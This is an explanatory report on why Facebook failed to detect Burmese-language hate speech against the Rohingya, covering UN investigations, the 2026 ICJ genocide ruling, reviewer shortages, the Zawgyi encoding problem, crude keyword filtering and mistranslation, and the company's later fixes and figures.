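# Facebook's detection of Burmese hate speech and the Rohingya crisis

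## What happened to the Rohingya, and what did UN investigators say about Facebook?

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a largely Buddhist country. In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacre, rape and arson against them. The campaign forced more than 700,000 people to flee to Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Critical Hearings in Rohingya Genocide Case* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide.

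Most internet users in Myanmar in those years went online through Facebook, and many used little else. The platform's rules banned hate speech, meaning attacks on people for their ethnicity or religion, but users posted a great deal of it in Burmese, and the company (renamed Meta in October 2021) caught little of it. UN investigators looked at both the hatred and how the company handled it.

### From the riots of 2012 to the campaign of 2017

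Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law ties full citizenship to membership of recognised "national races". The state does not count the Rohingya among them, so most are stateless. Many in the Buddhist majority regard them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, and officials have long called them "Bengalis". The Rohingya have also faced restrictions on marriages and births.

In late May 2012 a group of men raped and murdered a Buddhist woman in Rakhine. A crowd killed ten Muslim men days later, and rioting between Buddhists and Muslims broke out in June and again in October. The government counted 192 dead and more than 8,600 destroyed houses. About 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, lost their homes, and many were still living in camps years afterwards. In 2013 the violence spread to towns far from Rakhine, where mobs attacked Muslims who were not Rohingya.

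The army's part grew in October 2016, when an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked three border police posts. Soldiers responded with what the army called "clearance operations" in Rohingya villages, and tens of thousands of people fled. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked again, hitting around thirty police posts and an army base. The operations that followed were much larger. The judges in The Hague accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and put the number of partly or wholly destroyed villages at about 392, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment with paragraph references.

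### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Myanmar also came online during these years. In 2012 about 1% of the population used the internet, because military governments had kept telephones scarce and a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. The government then licensed two foreign operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar. When they began service in 2014, the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50.

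Millions of people in Myanmar bought cheap smartphones without ever having owned a computer or used email. Shops sold the phones with the Facebook app already installed and often set up the buyer's account. For a time, some operators charged nothing for Facebook data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population. Ministries and the army also made their announcements on Facebook, so new users saw government notices and rumours about Muslims in the same feed and had few other places to check either.

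### What happens to a post

How far a hateful post spreads on Facebook depends on moderation, which determines whether it may stay up, and on feed ranking, a separate process that determines who sees it and how near the top of their feed.

Moderation often starts when a reader reports a post and picks a reason. The report goes into a queue. A human reviewer, usually employed by a contractor, compares the post with Facebook's written rules, then removes it, leaves it up or passes it to someone more senior. The reader gets a short notice of the outcome.

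Software can start the process without a report. Engineers collect posts that reviewers have labelled as hateful or harmless and use them to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. The company sets thresholds on that estimate. For example, it might automatically delete anything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

Each stage can fail. Users report a post only if they object to it, and in a group whose members all agree about Muslims, there may be nobody who does. Reviewers have to know the language, including its slang. A classifier needs examples in that language that people have already found, read and labelled.

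Feed ranking runs every time a user opens the app. The software gathers recent posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, and estimates how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each one. It then combines the estimates into a score. In simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

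Suppose Facebook ranked posts only by likely likes, worth 1 point each, and shares, worth 5. The real weights were different and changed often. A family photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share would score 0.25. An alarming rumour with a 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a share would score 0.50 and appear higher. The score doesn't measure whether the rumour is true or breaks a rule. Facebook can push suspect posts down the feed, but reviewers or classifiers have to identify them first. Posts that moderation misses are ranked like any others. Amnesty International and Rohingya plaintiffs later built their case against Meta largely on that point.

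### The warnings

People who knew the country told Facebook about the danger early, and several did so in person:

- **November 2013.** Aela Callan, a journalist and documentary maker, met Elliot Schrage, then Facebook's head of communications and public policy, and raised the spread of anti-Muslim hatred on the platform.
- **March to December 2014.** Matt Schissler, a researcher who had worked in Myanmar, described hate speech, false rumours and fake accounts to Facebook staff in a series of calls and messages.
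- **July 2014.** A false story that a Muslim teashop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook. Two men died in the riots that followed, and the authorities cut off access to the site in the city.
- **May 2015.** David Madden, who founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in California. He compared the platform's possible role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.
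- **September 2017.** With the army's campaign under way, chain messages on Facebook's Messenger service warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one. Local organisations alerted the company.
- **April 2018.** Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited those messages in an interview as a case that the company's systems had detected. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after days of circulation.

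None of these people predicted the operations of August 2017, and most of what outsiders know about the private meetings comes from the people who gave the warnings. Still, the record strongly suggests that someone at the company had heard of the problem. The Mandalay riots alone were public, deadly, and obviously linked to a Facebook post.

### Who posted the hatred

Nationalist monks were the most visible source of anti-Muslim hate speech on Facebook. The best known, Ashin Wirathu, told his large Facebook following that Muslims were out-breeding Buddhists and taking over the country. Facebook removed his page in early 2018. Ordinary users repeated such claims and added their own in posts and comments, and the comments were often cruder. In a 2018 investigation, Reuters found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech against Rohingya and other Muslims, some of which compared people to dogs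 and maggots (Taipei Times, 2021).

The military used Facebook both openly and covertly. On 2 September 2017, while villages were burning, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his Facebook page that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". In October 2018, Paul Mozur reported in *The New York Times* that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret military operation on the platform. They built followings for pages about pop stars, models and other harmless subjects, then used the pages to spread rumours and abuse. Military intelligence was also behind the rumours of September 2017 that set Muslims and Buddhists against each other, according to CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, an entry in a law database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The army was therefore at least partly responsible for the Messenger warnings listed above.

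By then Facebook had begun to remove the network. In August 2018 it took down 52 pages and 18 accounts, which had almost 12 million followers in total. It said that many of the pages had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the military's messages.

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2018 to collect evidence for future trials, produced the fullest study of the covert pages. Its analysis, published in March 2024, covered 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017, just before, during and after the worst of the violence. The investigators linked the pages through shared creators, administrators and editors, and through shared internet addresses, some of which the military used. Several pages also posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. Many of the pages showed no outward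 connection to the army.

The investigators concluded that the military had acted in a "systematic and coordinated" way to spread material meant to create fear and hatred of the Rohingya. The evidence that the military was behind the pages is strong, because it rests on records of accounts and connections and not only on resemblance between posts. But the investigators chose pages that they could link to the military, so their findings do not show how much of all the anti-Rohingya material on Facebook the army produced. The IIMM's description of the network as having "the potential to reach an audience of millions" refers to its followers, not to how many people read a given post or what they did next.

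### What the Fact-Finding Mission found

Six years before that analysis, another UN body had examined Facebook's part in the crisis. The Human Rights Council set up the Fact-Finding Mission in March 2017 to investigate abuses in Myanmar. Its three members were Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia, Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia. Myanmar refused to let them in. Their staff interviewed 875 victims and witnesses outside the country and checked the testimony against satellite images, photographs, videos and documents. The Mission drew conclusions where it had "reasonable grounds" to do so, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

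The UN investigators' main report, released in August 2018, was chiefly about the army. The investigators called for the army chief and five other commanders to be prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Facebook banned the top generals the same day, according to the news report *US judge orders Facebook to release anti-Rohingya content for genocide case*.

To investigate hate speech, the Mission examined posts, speeches, publications and videos. It came across more than 150 public social media accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hatred of Muslims or of the Rohingya in particular. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. In its longer report of September 2018, the Mission said it had no doubt that hate speech on Facebook and elsewhere had significantly raised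 tensions and made people more receptive to calls for violence.

The Mission described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. It could draw on its own experience with a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly working with the investigators. Some of the comments called for his death. Mission staff reported the post four times, and each time Facebook answered that it broke no rule. The company took the post down weeks later, after the Mission had found a personal contact there, but months after that the investigators could still find at least 16 copies. The man received multiple death threats. One case cannot establish how often Facebook made this kind of mistake, but it shows that Facebook left up a post that threatened someone's life even after four reports from a UN investigation, which had far more standing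 to complain than an ordinary user in Rakhine.

The investigators also regretted that Facebook could not give them data on hate speech specific to Myanmar. Without such data, outsiders could not judge whether the company's response matched the size of the problem.

Whether posts led to killings is the most contested question, and the Mission was more careful about it than many later summaries suggest. Darusman had told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and journalists have since often credited the UN with finding that Facebook fuelled the violence. In writing, the Mission linked Facebook posts only to increased tension and greater receptiveness to incitement. It asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far the posts had led to discrimination and violence. Researchers would need to compare records of the attacks with records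 of who saw which posts, in which townships and when, which Facebook held.

### The genocide ruling of November 2026

The work of both UN bodies reached the International Court of Justice, where The Gambia, a small Muslim-majority country in West Africa, had sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019. According to the IIMM's *ICJ* page, it gave the parties nine analytical reports, including one on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. The Gambia's lawyers used this material at the hearings in January 2026. They described a "systematic campaign" of propaganda by hundreds of military operatives using fake Facebook accounts (Hunt, 2026, *International Court*). They also cited a video, posted on Facebook in August 2017, in which a soldier encouraged violence against the Rohingya (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears*).

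The Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has held a state responsible for that crime. It also found, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide (nine to six), to punish those responsible (eleven to four) and to pass the laws that the Convention requires (fourteen to one). Myanmar must now make it safe for displaced Rohingya to come home, return or replace their property, and compensate them financially for any remaining loss. It must report to the judges on restitution and compensation within two years. The Court cannot enforce any of this, as PBS News pointed out in *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026).

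Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and the judges split over whether the evidence proved that intent. They had no written order to destroy the Rohingya, so they had to infer intent from conduct, which the Court allows only if there is no other reasonable explanation. Myanmar argued that its forces had been fighting ARSA's terrorism. The majority accepted that ARSA had attacked, but found many features of the operations inconsistent with a counter-insurgency campaign. For example, soldiers had directly targeted women and children, and had destroyed Rohingya villages while leaving non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that grave abuses had taken place, but thought that an aim of forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them.

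Part of that disagreement concerns the UN investigators. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, observed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the Court could rely on a criminal tribunal's judgments in its earlier genocide cases, over Bosnia and Croatia, but relied mainly on UN fact-finding in this one. The dissenters thought that even if all of that evidence were true, it would not conclusively prove genocidal intent.

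Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reported. It cannot appeal.

In its judgment, the International Court of Justice spends five paragraphs of its account of anti-Rohingya hate speech on Min Aung Hlaing and the Tatmadaw, Myanmar's armed forces, and eight on what it calls the "Facebook military network". The court also includes hate speech among its grounds for inferring intent. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes a passage in which the court says the state's conduct "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat" and so helped create a climate for their destruction. Of the forty-eight paragraphs on the factors behind the inference of intent, only three cover hate speech, and most concern what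 soldiers did on the ground.

The judges also held, by fourteen votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The two findings are compatible because propaganda can be evidence of what an army intended without being a direct public call for others to commit the crime. The judgment does not settle Meta's own responsibility, because the Court hears only disputes between states.

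## Why did Facebook's systems miss hate speech written in Burmese?

Facebook had turned down four reports from UN investigators about a single dangerous post. In August 2018, Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* drew on more than 1,000 examples of attacks on Muslims on the site, which its reporters had collected with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley's law school. These posts, comments, images and videos were nearly all in Burmese, and some had been on Facebook for as long as six years.

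In December 2013, for example, one user shared a restaurant's advertisement for Rohingya-style food and wrote that people must fight the Rohingya "the way Hitler did the Jews". The post was still up almost five years later. Another post, from September 2017, called for the destruction of their race. Eleven days after Zuckerberg told US senators that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers, a commenter on a blog item about a boatload of refugees suggested setting them on fire.

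When Reuters sent some of the posts to Facebook, the company removed them and said that all of them broke its rules. Since the violations were clear, either nobody at Facebook had looked at the posts before, or somebody had looked but hadn't understood them.

Reuters did not explain how the team searched or chose what to keep. The 1,000 examples are a minimum and cannot show what share of hateful posts Facebook was missing.

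### How many reviewers could read Burmese

Reuters also worked out how many people read Burmese posts for Facebook, from interviews with former reviewers and from messages that Facebook employees had sent to activists in a private group.

| Date | Reviewers who spoke Burmese | Active users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1, a contractor in Dublin | not given |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not given |
| Later in 2015 | about 4, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million |
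| April to June 2018 | about 60 in Kuala Lumpur and 3 in Dublin | 18 million |

That is roughly one reviewer for every 1.8 million users in 2015, and one for every 300,000 in mid-2018. Jes Petersen, who ran the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, compared Myanmar with Germany, where strict hate-speech laws had led Facebook to hire about 1,200 moderators. Milko and Hammond put the proportional number for Myanmar at around 800 in *Facebook reveals AI weaknesses on hate speech*, a May 2018 article in *Frontier Myanmar*. Facebook would not tell them how many Burmese speakers it had, and said it had no data on speakers of the country's minority languages.

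Most of the reviewers worked for the consulting firm Accenture, on a contract codenamed "Project Honey Badger". The project began in Manila, where at first none of its staff spoke Burmese, so they sent possible hate speech in the language back to Facebook. By 2016, Accenture had moved the work to Kuala Lumpur because it expected to find more Burmese speakers in Malaysia.

Former reviewers told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that they were trained to leave a post up if in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quota. Most of the items came from user reports.

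Job advertisements suggest that Burmese was not a priority. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Victoire Rio, 2020) found that Facebook had listed the language as "ideal" rather than essential for a Myanmar market specialist. A contractor accepted only applicants who could legally work in Ireland. This favoured emigrants, many of whom had left Myanmar before Facebook became popular there and might not know the slang.

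### One word, two sets of codes

Because Facebook had so few people who could read Burmese, it needed software that could find hateful posts without waiting for users to report them. A company official told Reuters that its systems had trouble with Burmese because of the way fonts appear on screens. The underlying problem is how phones store the text.

A computer stores each letter or sign as a number. Unicode is the international standard that assigns those numbers. But software was slow to support Burmese, and Unicode's rules for the script kept changing until 2008. By then a local font called Zawgyi, which used the numbers differently, had caught on. It looked good and was easy to type, and phone makers installed it. Facebook product manager Sara Su wrote in *Update on Myanmar* that over 90% of phones in Myanmar still used Zawgyi in 2018.

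The word for Myanmar, မြန်မာ, shows the difference. Three Google employees, Carr, Hoffman and Swartz (2018), in *Fixing Burmese*, gave links to a search for the country's name typed both ways. The codes for this word are:

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1019 (m) | 103B (r) |
| 2 | 103C (r) | 1019 (m) |
| 3 | 1014 (n) | 1014 (n) |
| 4 | 103A (mark that silences a vowel) | 1039 (the same mark) |
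| 5 | 1019 (m) | 1019 (m) |
| 6 | 102C (a) | 102C (a) |

On a phone with the right font, both rows of codes produce the same word, but they differ in three of the six positions. Zawgyi puts the r first because its stroke starts to the left of the m, while Unicode always puts the consonant first. The two systems also give some codes different meanings. In Unicode, 103B is a y, and 1039 is an instruction to stack one consonant under another.

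A classifier processes the codes for letters rather than their shapes on screen. If engineers train it on Unicode posts, it learns to associate a hateful word with one sequence of numbers. The same word in a Zawgyi post is a different sequence, which the classifier treats as an unknown word or a jumble of other letters. A classifier trained only on Zawgyi posts has the same problem with Unicode posts.

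Training on both encodings would help, but Zawgyi also allows the same word to be stored in several ways. It has as many as eight codes for the r stroke alone, and a vowel may be stored before or after its consonant, according to the Unicode Consortium's guide *Myanmar*. If reviewers labelled 100 posts containing a certain insult, but users had stored it in five different ways, the classifier would have about 20 examples of each of five apparently unrelated words.

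Facebook also could not simply check whether a user had typed in Zawgyi or Unicode, because both use the same range of character codes and nothing in the text identifies the system. Software has to guess from which character sequences are more common in each, and short comments contain few sequences to judge by. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* confirms that Zawgyi had made it hard to train the company's classifiers. Facebook later addressed this by converting posts to Unicode before classifying them.

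Zawgyi was a real obstacle, but it excuses less than the company official implied when he told Reuters that it made racial slurs hard to identify. The most common slur against Muslims in Myanmar is "kalar", and its usual spelling doesn't change under the Unicode Consortium's published rules for converting Zawgyi to Unicode (*Zawgyi_my.txt*). A simple search could therefore have found the word in posts from almost any phone, although the rest of the sentence would have been harder to process.

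The problem was also well known. A year before the army's campaign, Justin Watkins, a specialist in Burmese at SOAS in London, told an audience in Yangon that Zawgyi was useless for searching or analysing text, and that converting it to Unicode was relatively easy (*Why we should stop Zawgyi in its tracks*, 2016).

### Too few examples to learn from

Zawgyi was not the only obstacle to training a classifier. In 2014 Facebook had just one reviewer who could label posts in Burmese.

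Users reported few posts, so reviewers judged few, and engineers had few labelled examples for training a classifier that might have found the unreported posts. Su told Milko and Hammond that much of the hateful content in Myanmar was unreported or misreported, and that Facebook could not get accurate signals from reports alone. When a reviewer wrongly cleared a post, using it as a training example could also lead the classifier to treat similar language as acceptable.

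Detecting hate speech was difficult in every language. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in *Hard Questions* (June 2017) that the company was "a long way" from being able to rely on artificial intelligence for it. By Facebook's count in May 2018, its software and staff found only 38% of the hate speech it acted on worldwide before a user reported it. But Facebook had many more reviewers for English than for Burmese to catch what the software missed.

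Outsiders know very little about what software Facebook ran on Burmese posts before 2018. Rio, who worked with Myanmar organisations on these problems, called the extent of automation unclear and dated the introduction of Burmese classifiers to the months after April 2018. Some detection existed earlier, since Facebook says it found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in late 2017 without a user report. Keyword searches or staff could have found those posts. Facebook has not said how many labelled Burmese posts it had, or how accurate its first Burmese classifier was at launch. It probably had no significant trained classifier running on Burmese posts during the attacks of August 2017, but that is an inference from scattered remarks.

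### Reporting tools that users could not read

Facebook relied on user reports, but people in Myanmar could not easily report posts. For years the site's menus, including the form for reporting a post, were in English, which most people there do not speak. Volunteers helped translate the interface, but the reporting tools did not appear in Burmese until May 2018, according to Khan and Taylor's *Facebook in Myanmar*. Messenger, which had carried the chain messages of September 2017, had no way to report a message until May 2018.

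Translating Facebook's help pages and rules into Burmese did not always help. Facebook wrote the help pages in Unicode, so the text was garbled on phones that used Zawgyi. In April 2018 it published its detailed rules in Burmese, but many passages were badly translated. A sentence about keeping abuse off the service became "we take our role seriously by abusing our services", according to a Reuters story carried by The Irrawaddy.

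Even when people managed to send a report, Facebook could reject it because they had reported the wrong part of a post. Activists told Facebook about a post, shared 229 times, that showed a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine with text calling him "a traitor to the nation". Facebook rejected a report about it, and the activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained why. The person had reported the photograph, which broke no rule, instead of the words above it, though a reviewer who read both together would have understood the complaint.

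Well-connected people could bypass the form by writing to Facebook's policy staff. But according to Rio, those staff did not know Burmese, could not remove posts themselves and worked outside Myanmar's office hours. Chris Tun, a consultant who arranged the government's meetings with Facebook after the Mandalay riots of 2014, told Reuters that officials also had to translate the posts they reported into English.

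### "Kalar", chickpeas and chairs

In May 2017 Facebook users saw the effects of software that searched for the word "kalar" without taking the rest of the sentence into account. The word traditionally refers to people or things from India, but Buddhist nationalists use it as an insult for Muslims, and it appears in many of the posts that Reuters found. It also forms part of ordinary words, including those for chickpea or split pea (*kalar pae*), chair (*kalar htaing*), camel and curtain. Burmese writers usually leave no spaces between words, so a program that searches for the slur also finds these words.

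Facebook's policy was to remove the word "kalar" when people used it as an attack and to leave harmless uses alone, but in practice it removed both. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* reported that dozens of users said the site had temporarily barred them. One had joked about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair. Another, the writer Aung Kaung Myat, was blocked from posting for 24 hours after warning friends that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word. A friend of his lost a post that did not contain the word but made a pun on a similar-looking phrase meaning "does it cure?", according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017). Facebook also removed a post that criticised extreme nationalism.

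Allan admitted the following month that Facebook had struggled to enforce the policy, and blamed the difficulty of understanding context. Users assumed an automatic filter was responsible for the removals. The pattern of removals strongly suggests they were right, although Allan did not say so.

The episode shows why a list of banned words works badly. Engineers judge a detection system partly by its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 posts contain "kalar", of which 300 attack Muslims and 700 are about chairs, food or the slur itself. Another 700 hateful posts do not use the word. A filter that removes every post containing "kalar" has a precision of 30%, because 700 of its 1,000 removals are mistakes. Its recall is also 30%, because it catches only 300 of the 1,000 hateful posts.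 Actual hateful posts without the slur were fairly common, including one found by Reuters that said to feed "them" to the pigs.

One Facebook user suggested that the filter should check the neighbouring letters, so that it would recognise the Burmese word for "chair", which contains "kalar". That would have fixed the most obvious errors, but to distinguish an insult from a complaint about the insult, software has to consider the whole sentence and often current events. Users could also avoid a filter by changing the spelling. The man who made the suggestion had put symbols in the middle of "kalar", presumably so that Facebook would not delete his comment.

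The removals lost Facebook goodwill among the people it most depended on. Angry users blamed the local technology workers who had been helping the company flag dangerous posts, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*.

### How a call to kill became a rainbow

Facebook also offered to translate Burmese posts into English, and Reuters tried the feature on a post from August 2017. The writer had said in Burmese, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", and added that none should be left alive. Facebook translated this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

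Facebook switched off Burmese translation on 28 August 2018, less than two weeks after the article appeared. A spokeswoman said the article and users' complaints had prompted the decision, according to the same Reuters story in The Irrawaddy.

Facebook later restored the translation feature, but it failed again in January 2020, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. Facebook's English translation of an announcement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader, repeatedly called him "Mr Shithole". Poppy McPherson, a Reuters reporter in Yangon, covered the mistake and the company's apology in *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (2020). Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the translation, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020).

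Both errors are typical of a translation program trained on too little paired text, meaning sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. Parliaments, film subtitles and bilingual websites provide enormous quantities of it for French and English. Far less exists for Burmese and English, and official documents and news articles contain little of the slang and abuse that people type on Facebook.

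In simplified form, the program scores each possible English sentence like this:

score = (how well it fits the Burmese) × (how natural it is as English)

The program needs paired text to learn about fit, but it can learn what natural English looks like from English alone, which is plentiful. With enough pairs, a wrong translation gets such a low score for fit that the program rejects it however natural it sounds. With few pairs, right and wrong translations get similar scores for fit. Suppose the correct translation scores 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01. If the wrong one sounds five times as natural, multiplying fit by naturalness gives it 0.05 against 0.02, and the program chooses it. Older programs calculated the two parts separately and newer ones blend them, but both can produce fluent English that has little to do with the original.

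Facebook did not explain to Reuters why the translation mentioned a rainbow, but the sentence looks like this kind of failure. The translation kept everyday parts of the original, such as "in Myanmar" and the idea that something should not be, but left out the reference to killing and the slur.

The Taipei Times reported Facebook's explanation that its system mistranslated Xi's name because its Burmese data had no example of the name and it guessed, and that the company's tests on similar Burmese words produced the same vulgarity. Translation programs often get names wrong because they have to build names missing from their data out of fragments of other words. Google's translation tool got the name right, so the mistake was avoidable in Burmese.

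Facebook told Reuters that the system it used to detect hate speech was different from the one it used for translation. The "rainbow" mistranslation therefore doesn't prove that the detection system misclassified the post, and nothing suggests that reviewers relied on the translations. But anyone at Facebook who couldn't read Burmese and clicked "translate" would have seen nothing alarming.

### Facebook's admission

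Mia Garlick, Facebook's director of policy for Asia and the Pacific, told Reuters for its August 2018 article that the company had been "too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society". The day after the article came out, Su wrote on the company's behalf that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" in Myanmar.

Su blamed low reporting rates, which she attributed to problems with the reporting tools and the display of Burmese text, and to users' unfamiliarity with the rules. She said Facebook would therefore invest in software to find posts that nobody had reported, and would have at least 100 reviewers with knowledge of Myanmar's languages by the end of the year, up from just over 60 in June.

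Reporting and research from Myanmar support each part of Su's explanation. But it starts with users not reporting posts and says little about who would have read their reports. Su wrote only that the review team had "had Myanmar language reviewers for several years". Reuters counted one in 2014 and about four in 2015.

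## Did Facebook's detection of Burmese hate speech improve after 2018?

When Su admitted in August 2018 that Facebook had been too slow in Myanmar, the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) was already studying the platform's effect on human rights there at the company's request. Facebook published BSR's report that November.

### The assessment that Facebook paid for

The research for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) ran from May to September. BSR read company documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted about 60 other people, including activists, officials and people from technology start-ups. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings Facebook had organised and once independently. They rated each risk by how many people it could affect, how serious and lasting the harm would be, how likely it was in the next five years, and how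 closely Facebook was connected to it.

BSR thought it highly likely that hateful posts would go undiscovered, since this had already happened and was still happening. It called Facebook "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence", but added that nobody fully understood how posts related to violence offline. In BSR's view, Facebook had not caused or contributed to these dangers and was only "directly linked" to them through its users. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which BSR applied, a company that has contributed to harm should help put it right, while one that is only linked to it does not have to provide the remedy itself.

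The best-known conclusion of BSR's report comes from Facebook's summary of it. Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, wrote that BSR found the company wasn't "doing enough" before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence, and that Facebook agreed (Warofka, 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*).

BSR made nearly 30 recommendations. It advised Facebook to adopt a human rights policy, keep building a team that understood Myanmar, invest in artificial intelligence, support the country's switch to Unicode, study how hate speech spread, and prepare for the 2020 election. It also asked for a Myanmar edition of the company's enforcement report, with the same measures that Facebook published worldwide, including prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules.

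Facebook paid for the study and commented on it before BSR finished it, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR said that the study was not an audit and that judging how well Facebook's policies worked in practice was outside its remit. The detection rates in the report came from Facebook. The report is therefore weak evidence that detection was improving, though it is useful for understanding what people in Myanmar wanted.

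A critic on the international law blog Opinio Juris objected that BSR looked to the future and barely examined Facebook's role in the atrocities (*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, 2018). The criticism is fair, since BSR wrote that its priorities and recommendations concerned the future, but it is partly a criticism of what Facebook had asked BSR to do. Michael Lwin, a technology entrepreneur in Yangon whom BSR had consulted, called Facebook's usual response to trouble "damage control" in an interview for *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* (Cheney, 2018).

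Facebook accepted much of the advice. Warofka said the company was looking into a human rights policy and agreed that it should publish more data on Myanmar. He gave a count of removals and a proactive rate, but no figure for prevalence. Most of the people BSR consulted had favoured opening an office in Myanmar, but Facebook declined because the government could put pressure on local staff. BSR had seen the same danger and advised Facebook to delay opening an office, since the company had just banned the country's top generals.

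### More reviewers, and software that could read both encodings

By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, almost the 100 that Su had promised. By the 2020 election it had more than 120, according to KrASIA's *Is Myanmar prepared to combat hoaxes on Facebook for the upcoming election?*. In *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon reported Rio's calculation that 99 reviewers meant one for every 202,000 of the country's 20 million users, compared with a global average of one for every 115,000. Facebook would have needed about 174 reviewers to match that average, and the danger in Myanmar was much greater than usual.

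Engineers were also building classifiers for Burmese. Facebook told BSR that it saw the classifiers mainly as a way to find posts for people to review. In November 2018 it extended them to graphic violence and to violent or dehumanising comments, which it would show lower in users' feeds until a reviewer had checked them.

None of this would have worked well while Zawgyi and Unicode posts looked like different languages to a classifier. From about 2018 Facebook converted Burmese text to Unicode before classifying it, and in 2019 it began converting posts for readers too. Facebook described the process, which works roughly like this:

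1. **Guess how the writer's phone stored the text.** Engineers trained a model on public Facebook posts whose encoding they already knew. It learned how often each sequence of codes occurs in Zawgyi and in Unicode. The Zawgyi codes for "Myanmar", for example, begin with 103B. In Unicode that code has to follow a consonant, so a word starting with it is probably Zawgyi.
2. **Convert the text for the classifier.** If the post is probably Zawgyi, software replaces and reorders the codes. The classifier then receives Unicode whichever phone the writer used.
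3. **Test the reader's phone.** The app creates a short string of codes and measures its width. Under one system the codes merge into a single character, and under the other they can stand side by side, so the width reveals which font the phone has.
4. **Convert the text for the reader.** If the post and the phone use different systems, Facebook's server converts the post before sending it.

Only the first two steps affect classifiers. The others let people read posts written on a different kind of phone, and a person has to be able to read a post before reporting it.

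Facebook handled the detection and conversion with a free Google library, which was considerably more accurate than the hand-written rules Facebook had used before. It trained the model on Facebook posts because they contain more slang, abbreviations and misspellings than ordinary web pages. Short comments remained a problem, and Facebook could miss some Zawgyi because its text did not all pass through a single point. The company gave no error rate and did not say how much the conversion had improved its classifiers. Still, the conversion was a sensible fix for a well-understood fault, and it probably helped.

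### The company's figures

Facebook measured its progress in Myanmar mainly by the proactive rate, the share of posts it acted on that it had found before any user reported them. The figures below come from Su, Warofka, policy director Rafael Frankel's interview with the news organisation Mizzima, and his *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar’s 2020 Election* (2020). The last two columns were calculated by multiplication.

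| Quarter | Hate speech acted on | Proactive rate | Found first by Facebook | Reported first by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | not given | 13% | – | – |
| Q1 2018 | not given | below 20% | – | – |
| Q2 2018 | not given | 52% | – | – |
| Q3 2018 | 64,000 | 63% | 40,300 | 23,700 |
| Q4 2018 | 55,000 | 68% | 37,400 | 17,600 |
| Q4 2019 | 50,000 | 85% | 42,500 | 7,500 |
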